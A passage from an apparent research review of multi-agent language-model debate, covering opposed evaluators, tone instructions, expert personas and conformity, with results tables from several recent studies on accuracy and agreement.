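Some of the extra false alarms may not be mistakes. One summary in the study reports that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel was responding to his comments on climate change and to Brexit itself. The source document supports only the second reading. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has several correct readings that lead to opposite verdicts. They had linguists look for such cases in the MeetingBank data, and the final labels marked 131 of 770 sentences as ambiguous.

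Opposed evaluators are good at exposing ambiguous sentences, because each side has a reason to look for the reading that supports its position. A model that read the debate and a list of types of ambiguity identified ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. With only the list, it reached 59.3%. Asking a model for 41 independent verdicts and checking whether they split almost evenly reached 52.0%, which is close to guessing. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, every method agreed better with the human labels, and the debate produced fewer false alarms.

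An opponent can be useful even if it does not improve the verdict, because it can show that a question has no single right answer. Designs that force a verdict, by vote or by consensus, discard that information.

### A strict evaluator paired with a lenient one

If an opponent shifts the threshold for acceptance, a designer might try to cancel the shift by appointing a second opponent with the opposite bias. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with six models that scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5. For essays, they prompted the strict evaluator to assume there were flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence. They prompted the lenient evaluator to recognise potential and give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. Each evaluator scored the text alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over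 four rounds. The final score was the average of the two evaluators' scores.

In the table, "error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, in points. "Rank" is Spearman's correlation, which measures how well the model's ordering of the texts matches the human one.

| Average over six models | Essays: mean score | Error | Rank | Summaries: mean score | Error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
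| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| One evaluator | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict evaluator alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Lenient evaluator alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Strict and lenient, debating | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two neutral evaluators, debating | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

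Debates between the strict and the lenient evaluator ended closer to the strict evaluator's score, so the two biases did not cancel. Essay debates ended at 2.90, below the 3.15 midpoint between the scores the two evaluators gave alone. Summary debates ended at 3.83, below the midpoint of 3.95. The results match a weighted average in which the strict evaluator's opinion counts for about 80% of the essay score and 71% of the summary score.

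Song and colleagues also argue that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measured both from the human average. Compared with the single evaluator, the lenient prompt raised summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict one lowered them by 0.26. This comparison is not perfectly neutral either, because the single evaluator's prompt for summaries already specified a "strict and consistent" evaluator. The lenient prompt's effect was therefore not always small, and the debate may have removed much of it, probably because the strict evaluator can cite a specific flaw, while the lenient one can often cite only the absence of serious flaws. The instructions for revising essay scores add to this imbalance, since the strict evaluator must accept only strengths it can verify in the essay, and the lenient one must lower any high score it gave without evidence.

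When the evaluators exchanged only reasons, with their scores hidden, their average error grew and their final scores were even lower. Seeing the other evaluator's scores therefore does not explain the downward shift.

Making both evaluators neutral returned the error on summaries to the single evaluator's level and removed about 70% of the extra error on essays. It helped rankings less. On essays, the rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.42 in the strict–lenient debates and to 0.45 in the neutral ones, so about two-thirds of the loss occurred even without opposing roles. The strict prompt alone hardly changed the rankings, as one would expect if it mainly moves the threshold.

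The results behind these averages differed widely between models. The strict–lenient debate more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error on essays, from 0.52 to 1.21, but left the error of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 unchanged at 0.53. The lenient evaluator's small error should also be read with some caution, because human raters scored these texts generously and a generous evaluator was bound to come close to their scores. Its rankings were slightly worse than the single evaluator's.

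### Hostile words, unchanged answers

The strict and lenient evaluator roles applied from the first score onwards. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested the effect of telling models to oppose each other only after each had chosen an answer. Groups of two or three recent models, including GPT-5.6, debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, it also reported how far it agreed with the other debater's message and which answer it now favoured.

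The tone strongly affected what the models wrote. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies and only 10–19% of hostile ones. An outside model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly confirmed them. But in two-member debates, the models changed their answer in only 4.1–5.2% of the turns examined, and over a complete debate they kept their original answer in more than 92% of cases.

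Hostile models could still agree with each other, so Qian also secretly told one debater to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The table compares how the other debater reacted with how it reacted at the same point in the original debate, in 300 cases of each kind.

| The other debater's reaction (%) | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reports strong agreement | 50.0 | 6.3 |
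| Leans towards disagreement | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Changes its answer | 6.4 | 7.7 |

Forced opposition made the other debater argue back but hardly changed its answer. It did make one model agree less with its earlier reasons. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B's average agreement with its own previous statement was 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after a forced objection. The average for another model, Inkling, fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

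The questions have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the models should have changed their minds more often. Its results may also not apply to factual questions, where an opponent can point to a definite mistake. The advocates in the study by Fang and colleagues gave way far more often, but they were defending answers the researchers had assigned them, and they ran on a much older model. Across these studies, opposition affected verdicts most clearly when it shaped the debaters' starting positions, as with the invented opening statements and the strict evaluator. An instruction that affects only the tone of later replies can produce a lot of disagreement in the transcript but hardly change the vote.

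When a model in Qian's debates did change its answer, it had usually just told the other debater that it strongly agreed with an objection. In one case, the other debater had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered. Models that share a prompt and much of the same knowledge can seldom tell each other anything new. Qian therefore suggests giving debaters different information or tools, but did not test the idea.

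## Do expert personas make debaters more accurate?

Telling a single model that it is an expert barely changes how many factual questions it answers correctly. In debates, personas lowered accuracy by several percentage points in one large experiment and raised it by a few in a smaller one. The difference may come from the instructions in the persona descriptions. Few experiments have compared a debate among relevant specialist personas, such as physicians discussing a medical question, with the same debate without personas.

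### Two ways a persona could help

A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and a typical answer uses only a little of what it has learned. Telling the model "you are a cardiologist" may lead it to write more like a cardiologist, and so to make distinctions that a general answer would skip, even though those words add no medical facts to the prompt.

Personas could also help a group without improving any of its members. Suppose three debaters each answer 70% of questions correctly. If they all miss the same questions, a majority vote also scores 70%. If their errors are independent and each debater is right with probability *p*, at least two of them are right with probability

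$$P_{\text{vote}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which comes to 78.4%. Each debater's accuracy could then fall to about 64% before the vote dropped back to 70%. A set of personas might therefore make every debater slightly worse and the group better, as long as it moved their mistakes onto different questions. Studies of single models cannot rule this out, because they test only whether a persona improves the model that receives it.

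### How designers write personas

Some designers write personas by hand, and others have a model generate them. The *MALLM* framework of Becker and colleagues offers three settings. One gives the debaters no persona and calls them "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on. Another describes them by the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. In the expert setting, a model generates specialists one at a time and, according to *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), receives the earlier ones as input so that it does not repeat them.

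In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of long debates, Llama 3.1 70B wrote three new expert personas for each question. In one debate, an "English instructor" made a logical error and the other two experts accepted it. A single case cannot show that the persona caused the error, since a model without one might have made it too.

The framework's setting without personas makes a fair comparison easy to run, but Becker and colleagues used expert personas in every debate when they demonstrated the framework on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Those debates reached 60.8–62.9% accuracy, depending on who could read whose messages, compared with 56.9% for a single model reasoning step by step. These results don't show how much the personas contributed. In another demonstration, changing an instruction shared by all the debaters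 made a large difference. Accuracy was 61.4% when they had to look for weaknesses in each other's answers, 58.6% with a neutral instruction, and 52.2% when they had to follow a fixed reasoning format.

### Single models with a persona

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. The personas were 112 occupations and 50 social relationships, such as "friend" or "mother". The current version of the study covers nine open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The control was the same question with no persona.

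None of the personas raised accuracy significantly above the control, and some lowered it. Models were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate with a persona from the question's field, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with one from another field. That difference was statistically significant but amounts to only one question in 250. Roles defined by a relationship at work or school did slightly better than occupations, which is hard to explain if personas work by calling up professional knowledge.

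Personas could have an average effect of zero yet help on some questions and hurt on others, so Zheng and colleagues also tried to pick the best persona for each question. Using the answer key to pick raised accuracy considerably, but it probably would have even if personas had only random effects, because 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question are likely to include a right answer. Picking without the key is a more useful test. One method trained a classifier to recognise a question's field, which it did 78% of the time, and then used the persona that had worked best on other questions in that field. This and the other methods mostly did only slightly better than picking a persona at random, and they did worse for Qwen2.5-72B.

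This is discouraging for automatic persona generation, which also depends on deciding who is suited to a question before anyone knows the answer. The two tasks differ slightly, though, because Zheng and colleagues chose from a fixed list of short job titles, while a generator can write a description for each question.

### Answers that look more expert

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions may miss benefits that show up in longer answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared no role with a generic expert role, such as "You are an expert economist", and with two ways of choosing from 38 detailed role prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had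 produced them. The accuracy scores are also that model's ratings, not checks against an answer key.

| Mean rating out of 5 | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | All six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role matched by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role shortlisted by similarity, then chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

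The roles made answers look more expert and less clear, but left the accuracy rating almost unchanged. The detailed prompts were partly responsible, since Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage professional terminology, but the one-line generic expert prompt had the same effect to a lesser degree. Answers with detailed roles were also much longer, and model judges tend to reward length, so the depth ratings may be too high.

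Having a model choose the role worked better than choosing it by text similarity alone, but only about as well as assigning no role. The best role method scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

In a debate, other debaters and sometimes a judge read these answers. An answer that looks more expert without being more accurate could persuade a debater who has the correct answer to abandon it. A persona that does not change a single model's accuracy could therefore still do harm in a group, although these ratings do not test that possibility.

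### From near-identical to contrasting personas

In *ChatEval*, an early study of personas in debate, debaters with different role descriptions did better than debaters who shared one. This result does not show whether either arrangement is better than giving debaters no role descriptions.

Ferreira and colleagues compared all three in September 2026, using the 23 small open-weight models whose debates without personas had only tied with voting. The researchers wrote 50 deliberately extreme personas, including a Roman jurist who follows precedent strictly, a deep-sea volcanologist, a systems engineer preoccupied with error states, and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles and cryptic remarks.

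To measure how much three personas differ, they fed each description to the debating model and recorded the model's internal state as a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The similarity *s* of two such lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The diversity of a trio is then

$$D = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s_{12} & s_{13} \\ s_{12} & 1 & s_{23} \\ s_{13} & s_{23} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

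This value is 0 if any two of the personas are identical and 1 if all three are unrelated. When every pair has the same similarity *s*, it simplifies to (1 − *s*)²(1 + 2*s*), which is 0.5 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.028 for a similarity of 0.9. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues ranked all 19,600 possible trios and ran debates with eleven of them, from the most alike to the most different. The table shows these two extremes.

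| Change from debate without personas (points) | Most similar trio | Most different trio |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were correct) | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Across the four tasks with an answer key, including arithmetic, even debates with the most different personas averaged 81.9%, 2.5 points below debates without personas. Debate without personas had gained four points over a single answer, so adding these personas cancelled more than half of that gain.

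On commonsense questions, 19 of the 23 models did worse when they debated as the most different trio. On MMLU, nine models gained, nine lost and five stayed level, so the average loss came from large drops in a few weak models. The biography result is also uncertain because it depended on which model judged the claims. The loss was clear with a Google model as judge, but not with either of the two OpenAI models.

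The comparison with plain debate is slightly flawed because the debaters with personas all ran at a temperature of 1.0, while those without ran at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0. When Ferreira and colleagues made the same temperature change in voting without debate, accuracy moved by less than half a point, so temperature probably does not explain losses of four to seven points. It could account for a little of the smaller losses.

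### Why contrasting personas did less harm

Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax", meaning that playing any character uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. The longer prompt is not the cause, because the descriptions are only 11 to 19 words long and their length explains less than 9% of the differences between them. On this account, contrasting personas do less damage because they avoid giving all the debaters the same bias, which a vote could not remove.

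Trios with more diverse personas did not disagree more often in their first answers. Within each model, the correlation between a trio's diversity and the amount of disagreement in the first round averaged −0.01. If different personas spread errors across different questions, disagreement should have risen with diversity, and this is the most direct test of that idea so far.

The most similar trios may also have happened to contain worse personas. They typically consisted of three characters who judge everything by a single measure. The harm done by individual personas varied by as much as 21 points, and each model debated with only one trio at each level of diversity. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the particular personas used.

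The results suggest how *ChatEval* could find that diverse roles work better than a shared one without showing that roles help. If similar personas do the most harm, debaters with different personas will be more accurate than debaters who share one, even when debaters with no persona would be the most accurate.

Stronger models lost less accuracy (rank correlation 0.46, *p* = 0.027). The largest, Llama 4 Scout, got three more questions right out of 100 on MMLU, and two more on the commonsense test, with the most different personas than with none. A frontier model might therefore lose nothing. But Zheng and colleagues found no such trend in single models, and more of their personas harmed the larger Llama 3 model than the smaller.

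These results don't settle whether specialist personas help, because nobody matched the personas to the questions. A volcanologist, for example, has no special expertise in school word problems.

### Legal experts on legal questions

*L-MAD*, a July 2026 study of debate about the Japanese Civil Code, comes closer to the intended use of expert personas. Nguyen and colleagues tested four models on 264 questions from three years and averaged the accuracy for each year.

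| Average accuracy (%) | Single model | Vote over three answers | Debate until consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Debate raised accuracy by up to eight points for two models, did not help the strongest, and lowered accuracy by three to seven points for the weakest. The gain from 80.9% to 88.5% means about 21 more questions were answered correctly. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. A gap like this is more likely to appear by chance among eight comparisons, but Qwen3-8B gained a similar amount, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

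Nguyen and colleagues' experiment does not establish their claim that assigning distinct expert personas caused the improvement. They ran no debate without personas, and their single-model prompt also describes a legal expert, so the experiment compares one expert with several who talk to each other. Changing only the decision rule changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 3.7 points, so parts of the design other than the personas clearly matter.

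It is also unclear which personas produced the scores. The main text describes three experts that a model generated, but the appendix lists the judge and the two opposed lawyers, and the study gives no separate score for them.

The vote over three answers is a weak baseline, even apart from the extra answers that debate generates. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so a vote among them can correct very little. In four of the twelve combinations of model and year, the single model's accuracy was the same in all three runs. Personas may have added variety that a higher temperature would have added without them, though the published transcripts show no sign that they did.

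### Personas that describe a method

Personas helped a little in an August 2026 experiment that did include the missing control. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a method for deciding which debaters read each other's answers, but it also reports ordinary debates with and without personas. The debaters were three copies of either Qwen3-8B or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

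| Model and test | Questions | No personas (%) | Personas (%) | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: school word problems | 400 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B: the same kind with harder numbers | 400 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B: school science | 400 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B: graduate science (GPQA) | 150 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: competition mathematics (AIME) | 30 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 2 |
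| Claude Sonnet 4.5: olympiad mathematics | 100 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: clinical medicine | 100 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: graduate science (GPQA) | 100 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 2 |

Overall, personas added 18 correct answers out of 1,350 for Qwen3-8B, or 1.3 points, and 11 out of 330 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 3.3 points. The 6.7-point gain on competition mathematics comes from only two math problems.

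No single row is convincing, but all eight show higher accuracy with personas. If personas made no difference, eight results in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Personas also raised accuracy on every test when Wu and colleagues used their own debate method, and again when they mixed different models. Those comparisons reuse the same questions, so they add less support than independent tests would. Still, it seems more likely that personas helped slightly in these debates than that they didn't help at all.

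The personas were defined by how they reasoned, not by expertise in a subject. For mathematics, they were a rigorous formalist, a creative explorer and a systematic decomposer. For other questions, they were a fact checker, a reader who watches for traps and a reasoner who works by elimination. Each persona came with a short list of instructions. The formalist had to define every variable and justify each step, and the reader who watches for traps had to notice words such as "always" and "most likely".

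The debaters without personas did not receive this advice, and the advice alone may explain the gain. Giving all three debaters the combined advice would have tested this.

The advice would also help explain why Wu and colleagues found a gain on school word problems where Ferreira and colleagues found a loss. Telling a model to break a problem into parts helps with arithmetic, but telling it to speak in riddles is a hindrance. The two studies also used different models, so the content of the personas is only the most likely explanation.

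### A comparison that would isolate expertise

Four versions of the same debate would separate these possibilities. The debaters would have no persona in the first version, the same relevant specialist persona in the second, and different relevant specialist personas in the third. In the fourth, they would receive only the practical advice from the specialists' prompts, without the personas. If specialist knowledge matters, three identical cardiologists should be more accurate than three debaters who have only the advice. If variety matters, a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a general practitioner should be more accurate than three cardiologists.

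Such an experiment would have to be larger than most debate studies. If personas change the verdict on 10% of questions and raise accuracy by 1.3 points, as they did for Qwen3-8B, researchers would need about 4,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance threshold.

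## Do roles help debaters correct errors and stay consistent?

There is little evidence that roles make debaters better at correcting errors. Debaters change many of their answers whether or not they read each other's messages, and when a debater adopts someone else's answer, the new one is often no better. A role improves correction only if it makes debaters more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones. Most instructions that researchers have tested changed how readily debaters accept any answer, right or wrong.

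### Repeatable, in character or in agreement

"Consistent" can mean several things here. A procedure is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same question. A debater stays in character if it keeps the stance, persona or job in its prompt. Debaters agree if they reach the same answer.

Debate does not seem to make verdicts more repeatable. A single model's answers already vary. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o the same 198 science questions three times in identical words, and two answers to the same question disagreed 22.4% of the time. In seven of eight comparisons, accuracy in the legal debates of Nguyen and colleagues varied more from run to run than a single model's did, though three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of the spread.

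Staying in character is useful only in some designs. When a judge has to choose between two assigned answers, a debater that gives up its side leaves the judge without a full case for that answer. But consistency does harm when a group of experts is looking for the right answer and one of them keeps defending a wrong one.

Agreement among debaters is evidence of truth only to the extent that they reached it independently. Suppose three debaters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three always agree, but their answer is right only 70% of the time.

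*The Cost of Consensus* reports experiments in which agreement rose but accuracy did not. Ten copies of a small model, none assigned a role, revised their answers twice, either alone or after reading one another's reasoning. In the table, "agreement" is the share of copies that gave the most common answer, and the last two columns describe the debates.

| Alone → debate (%) | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
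|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard arithmetic | 61.0 → 58.8 | 73.0 → 83.5 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard arithmetic | 48.3 → 20.7 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard arithmetic | 41.0 → 39.3 | 46.5 → 67.6 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam questions | 66.7 → 60.7 | 81.7 → 90.1 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard exam questions | 65.3 → 62.0 | 84.1 → 83.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
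| Llama 3.1 8B, hard exam questions | 47.7 → 45.0 | 64.0 → 79.6 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Working alone was more accurate than debating in all six rows, although neither of the Llama gaps was statistically significant. Debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points in four rows. A control suggests that the content of the messages mattered little. When the Qwen copies read reasoning about unrelated arithmetic problems, their vote was right 63.2% of the time, 4.4 points higher than when they read reasoning about the problem they were solving.

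### What exchange adds on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave a theoretical reason to expect results like these. They model a debater's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The debater picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then reads the others' answers and adds one unit to an answer's weight for each debater who gave it.

Suppose every debater has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. A debater that reads three answers will on average read 1.8 right ones and 1.2 wrong ones. Adding these to its weights gives 4.8 and 3.2, so its probability of answering correctly is still 4.8/8, or 0.6.

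Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, state the general result as

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = Q_t$$

where *Q*ₜ is the group's overall probability of being right after round *t* and 𝓕ₜ is everything the debaters have said so far. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Individual debates still move, because a debater may happen to read three right answers or three wrong ones, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. A majority vote on the first answers has already collected the benefit of having several debaters.

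The result depends on the assumption that debaters count answers and give no extra weight to better arguments. Zhao and colleagues work out what would break it. Let *W*₊ be the extra weight that debaters put on the right answer because of some evidence, such as a checked calculation, and *W*₋ the extra weight they put on wrong answers. The probability of being right goes up only if

$$\frac{W_+}{W_+ + W_-} > Q_t$$

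In the example, adding two units of weight split 1.6 to 0.4 would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.64, while splitting them evenly would lower it to 0.58.

A role can therefore avoid the result only if it makes debaters produce or notice evidence that favours the truth more strongly than their current answers do. Adding arguments or disagreement is not enough. This would also explain why an appointed opponent helped on trick questions, where the first answer was usually wrong, so even an unreliable objection could favour the truth more often than that answer did.

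The weights are a modeling convenience, and real debaters can do better than the theoretical model predicts, even without roles. Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave no gain over voting with one three-billion-parameter language model, but gave a lasting gain with a newer four-billion-parameter one.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

To tell whether debaters respond to evidence or to how many others disagree with them, researchers first need to know which changes of answer the other debaters caused. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o, with no assigned roles, answer 4,900 exam questions. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 first answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

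| When the answer changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing others' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last two rows include only copies that switched to an answer another copy had given. Hao and colleagues call the three rows reconsideration instability, strict conformity and reasoning-only adoption.

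The models changed 37% of their answers on reconsideration alone, with no outside influence. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed once the copy saw what the others had chosen. A study that treated every change in a debate as persuasion would therefore badly overstate the effect of debating. The rates also depend heavily on the model. On reconsideration alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed about 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74%.

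Conformity helped somewhat on balance, but it could only spread answers that someone already had. Of the copies that were wrong and stuck to their answer when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues then built groups to control how many of a copy's four peers were right. The copy ended up right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. This looks a lot like the counting in Choi and colleagues' model, since a lone correct peer made little difference.

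Individual copies were more accurate on the disputed questions after reading the others' reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%). But the vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions under both conditions, because debate fixed 107 verdicts and spoiled 107 others. Debate also used 57% more tokens.

Debate has made weaker models less accurate on some questions. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini and two small open-weight models, again without roles. On CommonsenseQA, every team's vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than its vote on the first answers, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Several of these losses are within the margin of error, and the teams share models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent results. On school word problems, six of the ten teams improved.

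Teams of different models seem to correct more errors. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while single-model teams overturned 42.9%. I doubt that better discussion explains the whole difference, because a mixed team is more likely to contain a strong member whom two weaker ones have outvoted.

None of these debaters had roles, but Hao and colleagues also tested an instruction that works much like one. They predicted which fifth of the cases were most likely to end with a copy adopting another's answer, then reran those cases with a prompt that encouraged independence. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points, but accuracy showed no detectable change. When they used the answer key to give the prompt only to copies that were right and at high risk of switching, accuracy in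 that group rose by 14.6 points. Encouraging independence helps a debater that is right, but a designer who writes the prompts in advance doesn't know which debater will be right.

### An exception caught and a vote overturned

The transcripts Nguyen and colleagues print come from debates among legal personas, and they show how hard it is to credit a correction to a role. One concerns Article 102 of the Japanese Civil Code, which covers people with restricted legal capacity who act as someone's agent. Nobody can cancel their acts on grounds of capacity unless they were acting as legal agent for someone else with restricted capacity. The statement being judged describes that exception, so the correct answer is that the act can be cancelled. A single model overlooked the exception in all three runs. In the debate, the first agent cites it in its opening message and the other two agree.

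No debater changed its answer, so this was not a correction during the debate. The first agent read the article better than the single model had, perhaps because of its persona or some other difference between the prompts. The same thing happened in the study's other success, which required combining two articles.

In the transcript on Article 357, the agents change a correct answer to a wrong one. The article requires the holder of a pledge over land or buildings to pay the management costs. The statement they are judging adds "unless the contract provides otherwise", and the official answer is Yes. All three agents answer Yes in the first round. In the second, the first agent objects that Article 357 contains no such clause, the others repeat the objection, and the verdict becomes No. The objection is accurate about the wording, which may be why the others accepted it. The official answer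 presumably relies on a rule elsewhere that lets the parties agree otherwise, but none of the three legal-expert agents mentioned one.

In a fourth debate, the first agent misreads an article, the other two agree at once, and the agents only reaffirm the mistake in the second round. Longer debates generally did not help. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as Nguyen and colleagues added rounds but rose slightly as they added agents.

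A split final vote was at least a useful warning that the verdict might be wrong. For what Nguyen and colleagues call mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right 48% of the time, which is no better than chance because half the statements are true. Together these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 65%. That is close to the weakest model's score with voting and far below the other models' scores, so the rates probably describe the weakest model. Even so, a system could send split votes to a lawyer, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but it should not treat unanimous votes as settled, since about 30% of them were wrong.

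### Panels that combine several roles

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles in checking whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences as support. The domain expert checked that the evidence covered every quantity, name and part of the claim. The three judged separately, read each other's arguments, and judged again. Two matching votes decided the verdict.

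Ji did not run the panel with one role removed, and the single judge in the study was a different model, so the study does not directly show what a role added. The best clue is how strongly the roles' errors were correlated. Across six datasets, the correlation was 0.86 for the advocate and the domain expert, 0.65 for the skeptic and the domain expert, and 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. At the average of about 0.67, the formula for independent voters makes the three-role panel equivalent to roughly 1.3 independent voters. Separate runs of one model in the prediction-market study had a correlation of 0.68. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that assigning three roles made the errors almost no more independent.

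The domain expert mostly duplicated the advocate. The skeptic contributed more, especially on two datasets where its errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29 and 0.38. However, the advocate and the domain expert could outvote the skeptic even when it was right.

Ji also had a program rewrite the role prompts. The best version told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims rather than abstain. Accuracy on 120 new examples rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, and all seven additional correct answers were on examples where the panel had previously abstained. The gain is not significant after correction for the seven versions tested, and repeated runs of the original panel differed by about 3.3 points. Forty-nine of the 120 examples came out wrong under every version.

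Most second-round messages added little to the first round. The exchange still had some value, since hiding the earlier messages lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.8% on one dataset.

A larger study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), directly compared teams with and without roles. It ran 7,300 debates, mostly among open-weight models, on subjects from medicine to programming. Some teams had an evidence reader, a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer. For ethical questions, the roles included a deontologist, who judges actions by rules, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. When the researchers compared setups that answered the same questions and differed only in whether they used roles, roles had no detectable effect on how often the debates failed. The researchers varied the roles only as a set, so a useful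 verifier could have made up for a harmful skeptic.

Access to documents, by contrast, cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts. This result is expected under Zhao and colleagues' condition, because a document can favour the right answer in a way that a job title can't.

On six of the datasets, groups that began with a wrong majority ended up right about a third of the time, and groups that began with a correct majority lost that majority about 9% of the time. Members who started out right but in the minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

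Pitre and colleagues also report premature consensus, meaning agreement before anyone has properly checked the answer, in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because the model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates did not know the outcome. The study also had a model label 152 pairs of debates. Each pair had one right and one wrong verdict on the same question, and the model did not know which was which. It found premature consensus about equally often in debates with right and wrong verdicts.

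### Debaters who change character

A role has little effect if the debater drops it. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions about international relations in groups of five. Each agent gave its opinion privately before and after the discussion. Some groups were told to collaborate, and others to debate and stand firm in their beliefs.

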